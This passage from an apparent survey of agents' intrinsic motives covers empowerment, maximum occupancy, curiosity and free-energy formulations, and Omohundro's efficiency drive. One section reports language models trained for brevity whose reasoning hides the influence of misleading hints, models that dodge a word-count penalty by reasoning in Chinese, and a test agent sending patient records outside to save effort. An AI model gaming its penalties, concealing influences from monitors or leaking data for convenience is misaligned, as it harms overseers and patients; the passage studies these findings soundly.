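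OMNI's language model considers the agent's skills when judging whether a task is interesting, but its standard comes from human text, so its judgment isn't an intrinsic reward in the sense used here. People also wrote the formulas for novelty and learning progress, but those formulas measure something about the agent's own experience. OMNI still measures progress from the agent's own results, so the agent gets little practice at tasks it can't improve at, however fascinating a person would find them.

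The borrowing matters more when the language model also invents the tasks. In Crafter, the model could only reduce the chance of selecting some tasks from a fixed list, but not to zero. In the kitchen, the robot practised only tasks that GPT-4 had proposed. A robot whose body or senses differ from ours might learn a lot from activities that nobody has written about, and a model of human interests would be unlikely to suggest them.

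## Empowerment and keeping options open

Unlike OMNI, which relied on a language model to judge which skills were worth having, empowerment values a situation only by how much the agent could make happen from there. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce the idea in *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would rather have one, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't worked out when they might need it. They would also rather be rich than poor and free than imprisoned.

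An agent that seeks empowerment gets its reward for having options, even if it has no other goal to use them for. Bostrom's paperclip machine, by contrast, valued tools because they led to more paperclips.

### The formula

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. For an agent in state *s*, it is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; O | s)

- A is an action, or a sequence of *n* actions that the agent fixes in advance.
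- O is what the agent observes after the last action.
- I(A; O | s) is the mutual information between the two when the agent starts in *s*. It measures how much somebody who saw only the final observation would learn about the actions.
- The maximum runs over p(a), the probabilities of choosing each action. The calculation keeps whichever probabilities make the mutual information largest.

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. It normally describes how much information a sender can reliably get through a noisy telephone line. Here the agent sends with its actions and receives with its sensors. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe the quantity as the options "available and visible to the organism".

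Maximizing the mutual information matters when many actions do the same thing. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions have the same effect. If the agent chose all 100 equally often, the mutual information would be only 0.08 bits, because the one different action would rarely occur. Choosing that action half the time would raise it to 1 bit. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) uses this example to explain why the definition needs the capacity, although plain mutual information is easier to compute.

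### Counting cells on a grid

Suppose an agent on a grid can move north, east, south or west, or stay where it is. A move into a wall has no effect, and the agent observes only its position. Since nothing is random, its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells it can reach.

| Position | Cells within one step | Empowerment | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
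| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside a wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

There are 25 sequences of two actions, but many end in the same cell. For example, going north and then east leads to the same cell as going east and then north.

The first published demonstration of empowerment used a maze of 100 cells and sequences of five actions. Empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) in the most confined cells to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells) in the best connected ones. On an open floor, the agent could have reached 61 cells.

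Randomness reduces empowerment. Suppose one button turns a lamp on and another turns it off, which gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment. If the buttons swap their effects 10% of the time, the agent has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the result of each press, and its empowerment falls to 0.53 bits.

A screen that shows random pictures whatever the agent does gives it no empowerment. With a remote control that brings up one of 30 pictures at random, the agent can decide whether the picture changes but not what appears. The remote gives it about 0.9 bits of empowerment, slightly less than a reliable light switch, although each press brings 4.9 bits of surprise. The noisy television that trapped the curious agents therefore has little appeal for an agent that seeks empowerment.

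### A preference for states

An agent acts on this motive by using each state's empowerment as the reward for being there. On the grid, it walks away from the corner until it reaches the most open place it can find, and stays there. It never has to carry out the action sequences it counted, since empowerment depends only on what the agent could do.

Empowerment doesn't by itself make an agent explore. It gives an agent in a well-connected room no reason to find out what is in the next one unless the agent expects to have more control there. Salge and colleagues see empowerment as a complement to curiosity, because it identifies good places once an agent knows how its surroundings work.

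An agent rewarded for empowerment has a reason to stay alive, because a dead or permanently stuck agent can't influence anything it observes and so has zero empowerment. The reward therefore favours survival without including a term for it, much as the Mario agent's curiosity did.

Empowerment may also give an agent a reason to acquire certain kinds of knowledge. Suppose the left lever opens a door and the right lever closes it, but on half of all days the levers work the other way round. An agent that can't tell which kind of day it is has no control over the door, because each lever is equally likely to open or close it. If it can read a sign showing which kind of day it is, its empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues report more generally that an agent that can distinguish more situations never has less empowerment on average. However, empowerment gives the agent no reason to acquire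 information that doesn't increase its control.

The length of the action sequences affects which positions the agent seeks. An agent that looks one step ahead doesn't distinguish the middle of a small cell from an open field if the nearest walls are two squares away. An agent that looks five steps ahead would distinguish them but still ignore a movable box six steps away. In the maze, cells with more five-step empowerment tended to be closer on average to all the other cells, so a local calculation gave some information about the whole maze. Salge and colleagues consider it an open question when this works in general, though it can't work if everything interesting lies just beyond the agent's horizon.

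### Control the agent can perceive

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes empowerment as a measure of an agent's influence on "the world it can perceive", so it depends on the agent's sensors as well as its surroundings. Klyubin and his co-authors demonstrated this with a box in the middle of an open grid. The agent looked five steps ahead, and they varied whether it could push the box and whether it could see it.

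| | Agent can't see the box | Agent can see the box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can push the box | All cells equally good | Cells near the box better |
| Agent can't push the box | Cells near the box worse | Cells near the box worse |

If the agent could push and see the box, two routes to the same cell could count as different results, because they might leave the box in different places. An agent that couldn't see the box moved it just as much, but the box's position didn't count as part of its results. If the box couldn't be moved, it was only an obstacle, and seeing it made no difference.

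Better sensors can also make the motive useless. If an agent on the grid remembered every action it had taken, all 25 sequences of two actions would lead to different observations. Its empowerment would be 4.64 bits both in the corner and on the open floor, so it would have no reason to prefer either. Looking too far ahead has the same effect. An agent that looked 100 steps ahead in a maze of 100 cells could reach every cell from any other, so its empowerment would be 6.64 bits everywhere.

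An agent motivated by empowerment has no reason to be in one place rather than another if it can do and perceive everything. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the gods who took part in the Trojan War through human fighters. Somebody therefore has to choose suitable limits on what the agent can do and perceive, so empowerment depends somewhat more on human judgment than you would expect from its formula.

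### Having control and using it

So far, empowerment has meant the influence an agent could have. Philippe Capdepuy distinguished this from the influence its actual behaviour has. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the two quantities potential and effective empowerment, and illustrate them with a hiker. Climbing to a peak with many trails down increases the hiker's potential empowerment. Effective empowerment comes from having a repertoire of descents that end in different places.

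Suppose a robot stands in a room with four exits and can leave through any of them. Its potential empowerment is 2 bits, regardless of which exits it actually uses. If it has learned four skills, one for each exit, and picks among them at random, its effective empowerment is also 2 bits. If it uses only two exits, equally often, its effective empowerment is 1 bit, and if it always uses the same exit, its effective empowerment is zero.

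The skill-discovery methods from the previous section essentially maximise effective empowerment. They usually start from a fixed place, so they teach an agent to use the options it has there but not to look for a place with better ones.

Salge and colleagues suggested that keeping options open might prepare an agent for tasks it doesn't know about yet. They acknowledged that an agent that seeks only empowerment won't go to a goal that offers few options, such as a parcel's destination at the end of a dead-end corridor. *The Geometry of Empowerment* supports part of their suggestion with a proof for worlds with a finite number of states. In such a world, potential empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to a task that the agent learns about later, as long as the possible tasks are spread evenly.

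The guarantee fails if none of an agent's options matter for the tasks it is likely to get, however many options it has. It also fails in continuous worlds, where a state can have unlimited empowerment and be almost useless. Suppose an agent can move a lever by at most one millimetre and its sensors can distinguish a million positions. The lever gives the agent about 20 bits of empowerment, far more than being able to reach any of 100 rooms, even if the lever's exact position affects nothing else.

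### Why empowerment was hard to compute

An agent with five actions has 3,125 possible sequences of five steps, almost 10 million of ten and about 95 trillion of twenty. In a world without randomness, it can ignore all but one of the sequences that end in the same place. With randomness, it also has to find the best probabilities for choosing among the sequences.

The standard method for calculating empowerment is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action sequence equal probability, then repeatedly shifts probability towards the sequences whose results differ most from the average result. This works on small grids, but the agent has to repeat the calculation for every state it might visit, and it needs an accurate model of what its actions do.

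Researchers tried several shortcuts. One was to calculate a few steps ahead, keep only the sequences that contributed most, and continue from where those ended. From 2015 on, others used neural networks. VIM, for example, trains a network to infer which actions led from one state to another, and uses the network's success to estimate how distinguishable the actions are. LatentGCE, from 2021, learns a simplified model of the world for which the capacity has an exact formula. These methods worked in simple environments, but they plan fixed sequences of actions. An agent that can react to what it sees along the way often has much more control than one that must choose all its actions in advance.

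### Scaling Empowered Agents

The researchers behind *The Geometry of Empowerment* and two colleagues proposed a way around these problems in October 2026. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, estimate a state's empowerment from the number of different skills an agent can carry out from there. They train two policies together. The potential policy looks for places with many options, and the skill policy uses those options. In the survival game Crafter, training works as follows:

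1. The potential policy plays the first 100 steps.
2. The program draws a skill at random, represented by 16 numbers, and the skill policy carries it out for up to 900 steps.
3. As in skill discovery, the skill policy earns more reward the better another network can guess the skill from how the agent's situation has changed.
4. For each state that the potential policy visits, the algorithm estimates how identifiable eight randomly drawn skills would be if the agent started them there. The average is the potential policy's reward.

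The average is meant to be a lower bound on potential empowerment, since there might be better skills that the agent hasn't learned yet. The skills also react to what happens, so the method avoids the limits of fixed action sequences.

Crafter gives the agent 1,345 numbers describing the game and a choice of 17 actions. The policies used all 1,345 numbers, but the network that predicted skills received only the 12 that describe the agent's inventory. Ji and colleagues didn't want the agent to seek control over its health or hunger, because full control over health includes a skill for lowering it.

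After a billion steps, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode, although it got no reward for them. The best earlier method that used only intrinsic rewards unlocked about 5.5.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Ji and colleagues did not count the steps simulated to train the network that guesses skills, which added 0.9 steps for every step they counted. The restriction to inventory also helped, because many of Crafter's achievements consist of collecting materials or making tools, so control over the inventory is much closer to the list of achievements than control in general would be.

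In one episode, the potential policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills led the agent to make a pickaxe, collect stone, build a furnace, plant a tree or defeat an enemy. Gathering resources made more of these skills possible, so the potential policy learned to gather resources for the skills to use later.

The agent also learned to avoid or kill zombies and skeletons. Early in training, it built shelters from plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. These shelters appear in selected episodes from five training runs, which don't show how often the agent built them. An agent rewarded only for staying alive also learned to survive, but it didn't learn the more complex crafting, so a survival motive alone doesn't explain what the empowered agent did.

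Ji and colleagues tested the same method on a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, in an arena with a ball. When they measured empowerment over all 42 variables that describe the ant and the ball, the potential policy moved the ant to the middle of the arena. When they measured it only over the ball's position, the policy moved the ant to the ball, and the skills made it kick the ball in different directions. As with the box on the grid, the definition of control determined where the agent went. Neither VIM nor LatentGCE consistently brought the ant to the centre or the ball.

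### High scores without control

An agent can get a high empowerment estimate from trivial behaviour. If the network that predicts skills is sensitive enough, the ant can signal each skill by bending a joint slightly differently, without walking anywhere. Ji and colleagues add random noise to the network's input during training in these environments, so that tiny differences no longer identify a skill. They also restrict the kind of function the network can learn.

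Without that restriction, the estimate can be a poor measure of useful control. With a more flexible network, the estimates for the ant were higher, but the agent explored less of the arena. Estimates from different versions aren't strictly comparable. In the version with the ball, the ball reached 280 squares of the arena during training, compared with 539 under the standard method, and the skills barely moved it.

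To calculate a valid lower bound on empowerment, the algorithm has to subtract a term that also discourages exploration. In their Crafter experiments, Ji and colleagues left this term out at first and phased it in during training. The most successful agent in the study, trained without the term throughout, unlocked more than 9 achievements, but its reward was not a valid estimate of empowerment. When the term was included from the beginning, the agent unlocked far fewer. Some of the credit for the agents trained with the phased-in term should therefore go to the more exploratory reward they began with.

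The researchers also prove that the bound keeps improving during training, but only for a network that always makes the best possible guess. They note that this assumption doesn't hold in practice.

### The maximum occupancy principle

An empowered agent can sit in the middle of a room forever and leave its options unused. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose a motive that makes this impossible. Their maximum occupancy principle holds that an agent acts to go through as many different sequences of actions and states as it can. The reward for one step is

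r = −α log₂ π(a|s) − β log₂ p(s′|s,a)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's policy chose the action, p(s′|s,a) is the probability of the state that followed, and α and β are weights. The agent therefore gets more reward when it acts unpredictably and when its actions lead to unlikely states.

A few simple situations show the difference from empowerment most clearly. In the table, both weights are 1 and the agent chooses each available action equally often.

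| Situation | One-step empowerment | Average occupancy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Five moves to five different cells | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Five actions that all do the same thing | 0 | 2.32 bits |
| One action, while a screen shows one of 30 random pictures | 0 | 4.91 bits |
| Death (one action, one state) | 0 | 0 |

When β is above zero, an agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle is rewarded for variety whether or not it controls that variety, so it can be drawn to a noisy television much like an agent that seeks surprise. If β were zero, it would be rewarded only for the variety of its own actions.

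Both motives give an agent a reason to stay alive, but the maximum occupancy principle also gives it a reason to keep moving. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that food and other rewards are only means to this end. Their simulated agents sought resources so they could keep moving, and the researchers describe some of the resulting behaviour as dancing, hide-and-seek and a basic form of altruism. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extended the principle to agents that can't observe everything around them. These agents switched between seeking food and exploring among food sources, depending on how much energy they had and what they believed about their surroundings.

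### Six motives in a hundred rooms and corridors

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, compared six motives under the same conditions: novelty, surprise, information gain, empowerment, the maximum occupancy principle, and a motive that rewards an agent for reaching places that are hard to get to from elsewhere. The agents started with no knowledge of their world and learned a model of it by counting what followed each action.

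Each world had 100 states, arranged in rooms and corridors. The researchers built five kinds:

- neutral worlds with four ordinary rooms
- worlds with a sink, a room that 50 extra one-way connections lead into
- worlds with a source, a room that 50 extra one-way connections lead out of
- worlds with a room where every action leads to a random neighbouring state
- mixed worlds with one room of each kind.

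Each agent ran for 2,000 steps in 50 worlds of each kind, and its success was measured in three ways. The table gives the best single motive overall, based on a larger set of 135 variations.

| What the agent should achieve | Measure | Best single motive |
|---|---|---|
| Discover every state | Share of states it hasn't visited | Information gain |
| Understand the world | Error in its predicted probabilities | Information gain |
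| Keep checking every state | How evenly it spreads its visits | Novelty |

The best-performing motive depended on the layout. In the worlds with a sink, novelty was also best at discovering states. An agent that seeks information gain tends to try every action, and many of those actions sent it back to the sink. In worlds with many branches, novelty did badly because the agent often followed one path to new states and left other actions untested. Surprise did about as well as information gain in several worlds, but the surprise-seeking agent spent much of its time in the random room once it had learned enough.

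An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three measures. A mixture weighted towards information gain was also close to the best at finding external rewards, including one that appeared without warning after 2,000 steps.

The agents that sought empowerment performed poorly everywhere because they undervalued unexplored states. Before an agent has tried any action in a state, its model gives all 100 possible results the same probability. Every action then seems to have the same effect, so the state's estimated one-step empowerment is zero. The agent can't distinguish unexplored states from a random screen it can't influence, so it prefers to stay where it has already been. The agents usually stayed in the sink, which was easy to enter and hard to leave.

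Agents given an accurate model of the world spent most of their time in the source room, which had the most options. Gruaz and colleagues therefore conclude that the calculation is unsuitable for exploration, but they do not conclude that empowerment is a poor motive for gaining control. The agent in Crafter presumably avoided this problem because its skill policy earned rewards for reaching distinguishable results, which kept it trying new things.

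### Lava and ice

Randomness in those worlds could waste an agent's time but couldn't kill it. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) used a more dangerous world, where agents started in the corner of a grid with walls, slippery ice and lava that ended the episode. To leave the first area, an agent had to pass through a narrow gap between walls and lava. It could then take a short route across ice or a longer one across solid ground.

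The first set of agents knew their position and direction, and ran for 10,000 steps. The agent that sought information gain explored most thoroughly, but it kept returning to the ice to learn to predict it and often slid into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment never died, because it stayed at the start.

Part of this caution probably comes from how Mantiuk and colleagues calculated empowerment. They looked only one step ahead, and the agent could go forward, turn left or turn right. On solid ground, these actions always lead to three different states, even if the agent faces a wall, because a blocked move leaves it in place and a turn changes its direction. Once the agent knew the results of its actions, a corner had an empowerment of 1.58 bits, the same as the middle of the largest room. An agent with a longer horizon would have had more reason to leave.

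With empowerment added to information gain, the agent explored most of the grid but avoided the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control what happened there, so it discovered more states per death.

A second set of agents, based on the DreamerV3 algorithm, had to learn from images how to represent the world, which changed what the motives rewarded. The agent's representation of a familiar place kept shifting slightly, so an agent that sought novelty could collect rewards without going anywhere new. The agent that sought information gain was distracted by walls that moved at random, although in theory information gain should ignore noise. Its reward measured the difference between its prediction and its interpretation of the next image, and this difference can stay large when the image is truly unpredictable. Empowerment again failed to get the agent out of the first area.

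Mantiuk and colleagues then trained these agents in four simpler kinds of world, either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. The agents had only intrinsic rewards during training and only an external reward when later tested in new layouts. Novelty and information gain prepared the agents best for predictable worlds, while empowerment worked better in random ones. Combining information gain with empowerment was generally at least as good as either alone.

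In the predictable worlds, the agent with empowerment settled in a "comfort zone" away from walls and lava, where nothing could reduce its options. In the random worlds, walls and balls could get in its way wherever it stood, so it kept moving to preserve its control and saw much more of the world than it did when it was safe.

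## Efficiency and the minimisation of surprise

The agent that settled away from walls and lava was protecting its options. An agent that aims only to avoid waste would seem to have even less reason to move, because every step uses time and energy. Whether it grows depends on what it is saving those resources for.

### Omohundro's efficiency drive

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argues that everything an agent does takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). An agent that uses less of these per result can achieve more with the same supply. He therefore expects almost any goal-directed agent to look for faster algorithms, better data compression and hardware that uses less energy. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds that the agent should make such improvements early because it then benefits from them for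 longer.

An efficient agent also has to divide its resources well. Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, a little more of a resource should be worth the same wherever the agent puts it. Suppose two programs share 40 units of memory. With *m* units, one takes 900/*m* seconds and the other takes 100/*m*. If each has 20 units, they take 45 and 5 seconds, or 50 in total. If the first has 30 and the second has 10, they take 30 and 10 seconds, or 40 in total. At that point, one more unit would save either program about a second, so moving memory between them no longer helps.

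The principle can also be a reason for an agent to know less. Omohundro applies it to memory, arguing that an agent should keep every detail of a meeting with a tiger, compress less important experiences, and forget what will never matter again.

Looking for improvements uses resources too, and so does deciding how long to look. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, replies that this regress ends when acting has a higher expected utility than more thinking. He cites an algorithm by Marcus Hutter that spends almost all its time running the best program it has and the rest searching for a proof that another program is faster. On large enough problems, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest possible program.

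### One tool, several goals

In all of these examples, efficiency is a means to an end. Suppose an agent has 100 units of a resource and each task uses 2, so it can do 50 tasks. If it spends 10 units on a tool that halves what each task uses, it can do 90 tasks with the remaining 90 units. After 10 tasks, the tool has saved the 10 units spent on it.

| What the agent pursues | Does it buy the tool? | What it does |
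|---|---|---|
| As many tasks as possible | Yes | 90 tasks for 100 units |
| Exactly 40 tasks, as cheaply as possible | Yes | 40 tasks for 50 units |
| Exactly 8 tasks, as cheaply as possible | No | 8 tasks for 16 units |
| The lowest possible cost | No | Nothing |
| The most tasks per unit spent | Yes | 90 tasks, and more if it can get a larger budget |

For the first three agents, efficiency is a means of completing tasks. The fourth agent's only final goal is efficiency, so it does nothing, because every task uses resources.

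The last agent also has efficiency as a final goal, but it wants to grow. Without the tool, it does 0.5 tasks per unit, however many it does. With the tool, *n* tasks take 10 + *n* units, so it does 0.5 tasks per unit at 10 tasks, 0.9 at 90 and 0.99 at 990. A larger budget lets the agent spread the tool's 10 units over more tasks, so a goal that concerns only waste gives it a reason to acquire resources.

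This appetite depends on the fixed cost, and it weakens as the ratio approaches 1. It also disappears if the agent can choose its tasks. Suppose one task costs 0.5 units and all the others cost 2. By doing only that task, the agent achieves a ratio of 2, which it can't match with the tool if the tool halves only the cost of the others. A wish to waste nothing can therefore lead to expansion or to almost complete inactivity, depending on the definition of waste.

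### Paying to think and to change habits

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) describes agents that weigh the value of a good decision against the information processing needed to reach it. It introduces them with the example of an antelope that would be eaten before it had chosen an escape route if it considered every one.

They measure the cost by how far the agent departs from what it would have done without thinking. The idea comes from physics. If a piston confines a gas molecule to a fraction *p* of its box, the work required is proportional to −log *p*, so confining it to half the box takes one unit of work and confining it to a quarter takes two. In the same way, an agent pays for narrowing down its choices. It maximises

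Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/p₀(x)]

Here U(x) is the value of action *x*, p₀(x) is the probability that the agent would take it out of habit, and p(x) is the probability after deliberation. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, in bits, and each bit costs 1/β. The best policy is

p(x) = p₀(x) 2^(βU(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Ortega and Braun use natural logarithms, which only changes the scale of β.)

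Suppose an agent uses an old method 90% of the time and a new one 10% of the time. The new method is worth 2 points and the old one 0.

| β | Cost of one bit | How often the agent uses the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 10% |
| 1 | 1 point | 31% |
| 2 | 0.5 points | 64% |
| 4 | 0.25 points | 97% |

At β = 0 the agent acts purely from habit, and as β grows it approaches the perfect maximiser of standard decision theory. At β = 2, it earns an average of 1.28 points and loses 0.62 for changing its habit, which leaves 0.66. If it always used the new method, it would earn 2 points but lose 1.66, which would leave only 0.34.

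In the formula, the habit is given, but if the agent can turn its new behaviour into a habit, the next decision takes less effort. Starting from a habit of using the new method 64% of the time, the same agent can expect 1.70 points per decision after subtracting that effort, instead of 0.66. Learning is then an investment, like the tool, and is worthwhile if the agent will face the same decision often enough. The agent has no such reason to learn for a decision it will make only once.

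The same trade-off predicts shortcuts. If an agent gets the same reward for solving a problem and for copying the answer, U is the same for both actions, so the choice depends on what the agent is penalised for. An agent penalised for computation will copy, while one penalised for departing from habit will do whatever it is used to, which might be the longer method. The theory also gives the agent no preference for unfamiliar actions. It may occasionally try one because its choices are random, but not to gain information.

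### Models trained to be brief

Developers now train language models in a similar way. Many models write out a chain of thought (CoT) before they answer, and every token, a word or part of a word, takes computing time. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 2,223 competition maths problems, using three methods to shorten their reasoning.

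| Method | Reward | When shortening stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | 1 for a correct answer within a fixed number of tokens | Once the answer fits the limit |
| L1 | Correctness, minus a penalty for missing a length stated in the prompt | At the stated length |
| Group length penalty | Correctness, plus a term for being shorter than other answers to the same problem | Only when no answer is longer than another |

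Under the group length penalty, three correct answers of 200, 600 and 1,000 tokens receive length terms of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, multiplied by a weight. A wrong answer never receives a bonus for being short, so an agent can't get the bonus by doing nothing. The method also reintroduces a kind of competition, because an answer receives a higher reward when the model's other answers are longer.

Training with these methods often shortened the reasoning drastically, but it also changed the models in ways the reward didn't measure. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether a second model could use a model's written reasoning to predict how it would answer a related question. The reasoning became less useful for this in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. For example, before training, one model predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the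 diabetic range. After training with L1 at a medium length, it did so in 91% of its answers for those patients, and its answers for other patients became much less predictable.

The loss wasn't inevitable. In one setting, the group length penalty shortened the reasoning by 65% and made it slightly more useful for prediction, so some of the original text was probably unnecessary.

The shortest setting of L1 hid some of what influenced a model's answers. The researchers added misleading hints to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. When one model gave the suggested answer, its reasoning appeared to ignore the hint in 40% of cases, compared with 6% before training. But even heavily shortened reasoning revealed when a model was adapting its answer to a user's opinions.

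A model can also reduce its penalty without becoming more efficient. Lewis-Lim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by MacDermott and others in which a penalty on the number of words led models to reason in Chinese. Presumably the counter relied on spaces, which written Chinese doesn't use between words, so the word count fell without a matching fall in computation.

It is harder to show that a model takes shortcuts because it wants to save effort. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes "effort minimization" among five motives for misbehaviour and describes test scenarios built around each. In one illustration, an assistant in an overcrowded hospital sends patient records to an outside service to process them faster. Risky behaviour was common across the 21 language-model agents tested. But the researchers had assigned a motive to each scenario in advance, and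 the model that judged the results was told what it was. A shortcut in such a test is therefore much weaker evidence of the motive than of the behaviour. The evidence from length penalties is limited in a similar way, because training for brevity may dispose a model to write less without giving it any goal of saving tokens.

### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that living things minimise surprise. His free-energy principle describes perception and action as two ways of doing this, and active inference applies the principle to action.

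An agent usually can't calculate surprise exactly, because it would have to add up every hidden cause that might have produced its observation. It can calculate an upper limit instead, the variational free energy:

F = −log₂ p(o) + KL(Q(x) ‖ p(x|o))

The first term is the surprise of the observation *o*. The second measures how far the agent's beliefs Q(x) about the hidden cause *x* are from the best beliefs it could hold after seeing *o*. The agent doesn't need to know either term separately, because F also equals the average of log₂ Q(x) − log₂ p(o,x) under its beliefs.

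Suppose a robot believes there is a 20% chance that a window is open. It expects a draught with probability 0.8 if the window is open and 0.2 if it is closed. Then the robot feels a draught.

1. The draught had a total probability of 0.32, so its surprise is 1.64 bits. The robot's old beliefs are also out of date by 0.28 bits, which makes F 1.92 bits.
2. The robot updates its beliefs and now thinks that the window is equally likely to be open or closed. This is perception, and it lowers F to 1.64 bits.
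3. Beliefs alone can't lower F any further, but the robot can act to change what it observes. If it shuts the window and the draught stops, the surprise under its original expectations is only 0.56 bits.

The shared name "free energy" reflects a mathematical connection. F can also be written as the size of the change in beliefs minus the accuracy of the new beliefs, which is the same trade-off that Ortega and Braun describe for actions. Their formula becomes this one if prior belief replaces habit and the logarithm of the observation's probability replaces value.

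### The dark room

An agent can minimise cost by doing nothing. Similarly, it can minimise surprise by finding a dark, silent room and staying there. Each glance at a street with 64 equally likely views carries 6 bits of surprise, while a glance at a room that is always dark carries none. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) raises this objection and adds that more surprising places may be better for the agent's survival.

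Friston, Thornton and Clark discussed the dark-room problem in a 2012 paper. A common reply is that an agent has prior expectations about the kind of life it leads. A human being expects to be fed and warm, so hunger in a dark room would be very surprising.

Suppose a robot expects its battery to be charged with probability 0.95. An empty battery gives 4.32 bits of surprise and a charged one 0.07. In a dark room without a socket, the battery soon runs out and stays empty. If the robot could keep it charged half the time outside, its average surprise would be 2.20 bits, so it should leave the room.

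This refutes the claim that every such agent must end up in the dark. But the robot could predict that its battery would stay empty, and then the empty battery wouldn't surprise it in the ordinary sense. For the reply to work, "expect" has to mean something closer to "want". Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, explain that active inference represents goals this way, as a deliberately biased distribution p̃(o) over observations. Setting p̃(o) proportional to 2^*r*(o) turns any reward *r* for an observation into such an expectation. The reply therefore works by giving the agent a goal besides predictability, and that goal functions as an extrinsic reward.

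Minimising surprise does not make an agent grow once its expectations are met. For example, a robot that expects only to keep its battery charged could stay in a dark room indefinitely if the room had a socket.

### Adding a term for information

The usual way to make the agent explore is to have it minimise expected free energy when it plans:

G = average of −log₂ p̃(o) − expected information gain

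The first term measures how far the agent expects its observations to be from the ones it prefers. The second is the amount it expects to learn. This term is subtracted, so an agent that minimises G favours learning more.

Suppose a robot sits in the dark. A sign outside shows which of two doors is locked, "left" or "right", and the robot considers both equally likely. Its preferences assign a probability of 0.4 to seeing darkness and 0.3 to seeing each version of the sign, and it plans only one step ahead.

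| Action | Distance from preferences | Expected information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark | 1.32 bits | 0 | 1.32 bits |
| Read the sign for the first time | 1.74 bits | 1 bit | 0.74 bits |
| Read the sign again | 1.74 bits | 0 | 1.74 bits |

The robot leaves the dark room to read the sign for the information, even though it has no use for the doors. Once it has nothing left to learn, it goes back.

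Supporters of active inference see it as an advantage that exploration follows from a single principle, whereas other methods add a bonus for it. Millidge and colleagues tested this claim mathematically. They extended the variational free energy into the future in what they consider the most natural way, and the resulting quantity discourages exploration. The original formula penalises changes of belief, so an agent that plans with the same penalty will avoid observations that would change its mind. To get the expected free energy, one has to subtract the expected information gain from their quantity.

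They then proposed starting instead from the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires, which does lead to a term for gaining information. A single formula can therefore produce both goal-seeking and exploration, but somebody has to choose that formula, and minimising surprise isn't a sufficient reason to do so.

In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, the conventional rule leads the agent to the dark room when its preferences are set to favour small prediction errors. The paper proposes making a scaling parameter positive, so that the agent chooses actions that should improve its model.

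The objection that this is curiosity by another name is therefore largely correct. *Scaling active inference* (2019) describes the information term as formally equivalent to mutual information and to the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty. It also uses a separate term for what the agent expects to learn about how the world works, which VIME approximates. The robot with the sign learned about the present state of a door, which is narrower information, but the mathematics is the same.

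The information-gain term also has the practical weaknesses of other curiosity rewards. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) analyses one case in which maximising the term promotes exploration and another in which the term is strongly negative and maximising it doesn't promote exploration. Expected information gain can't be negative, so in the second case the calculation does not measure what the agent would learn.

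Active inference does add a common unit. It measures both preferences and information in bits, so there is no obvious need for the weight researchers otherwise choose between extrinsic and intrinsic reward. But the strength of the preferences still sets the balance between the two. If the robot's preferences gave 0.8 to darkness and 0.1 to each version of the sign, staying would score 0.32 bits and reading the sign 2.32. The robot minimises this score, so it would never leave the room.

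Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, include such a weight as an explicit parameter, α. Their agent predicts the next state twice, the second time using the action it will take there. Its reward is the error of the first prediction minus α times the error of the second. With α = 0, the agent is rewarded for ordinary curiosity about whatever it predicts badly. A larger α draws it towards situations it already knows something about. At α = 1, errors of 5 and 2 give a reward of 3, but if both errors are 5, as they might be in front of a random screen, the reward is zero. The researchers report that the combination learned a better model of a simulated three-room world than curiosity alone. A preference for the familiar can therefore help an agent learn, provided that something else keeps it out of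 the dark room.

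## How these motives differ from human drives

A robot that leaves a dark room because its battery is low behaves much as the psychologist Clark Hull thought all animals do. In the 1940s, Hull proposed that animals act to reduce drives, which are internal states caused by bodily deficits such as a lack of food or water. In his theory, an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action that reduces a drive. This explains why a hungry rat searches for food, but it implies that a well-fed rat in a safe cage has little reason to go anywhere.

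### From drives to curiosity and competence

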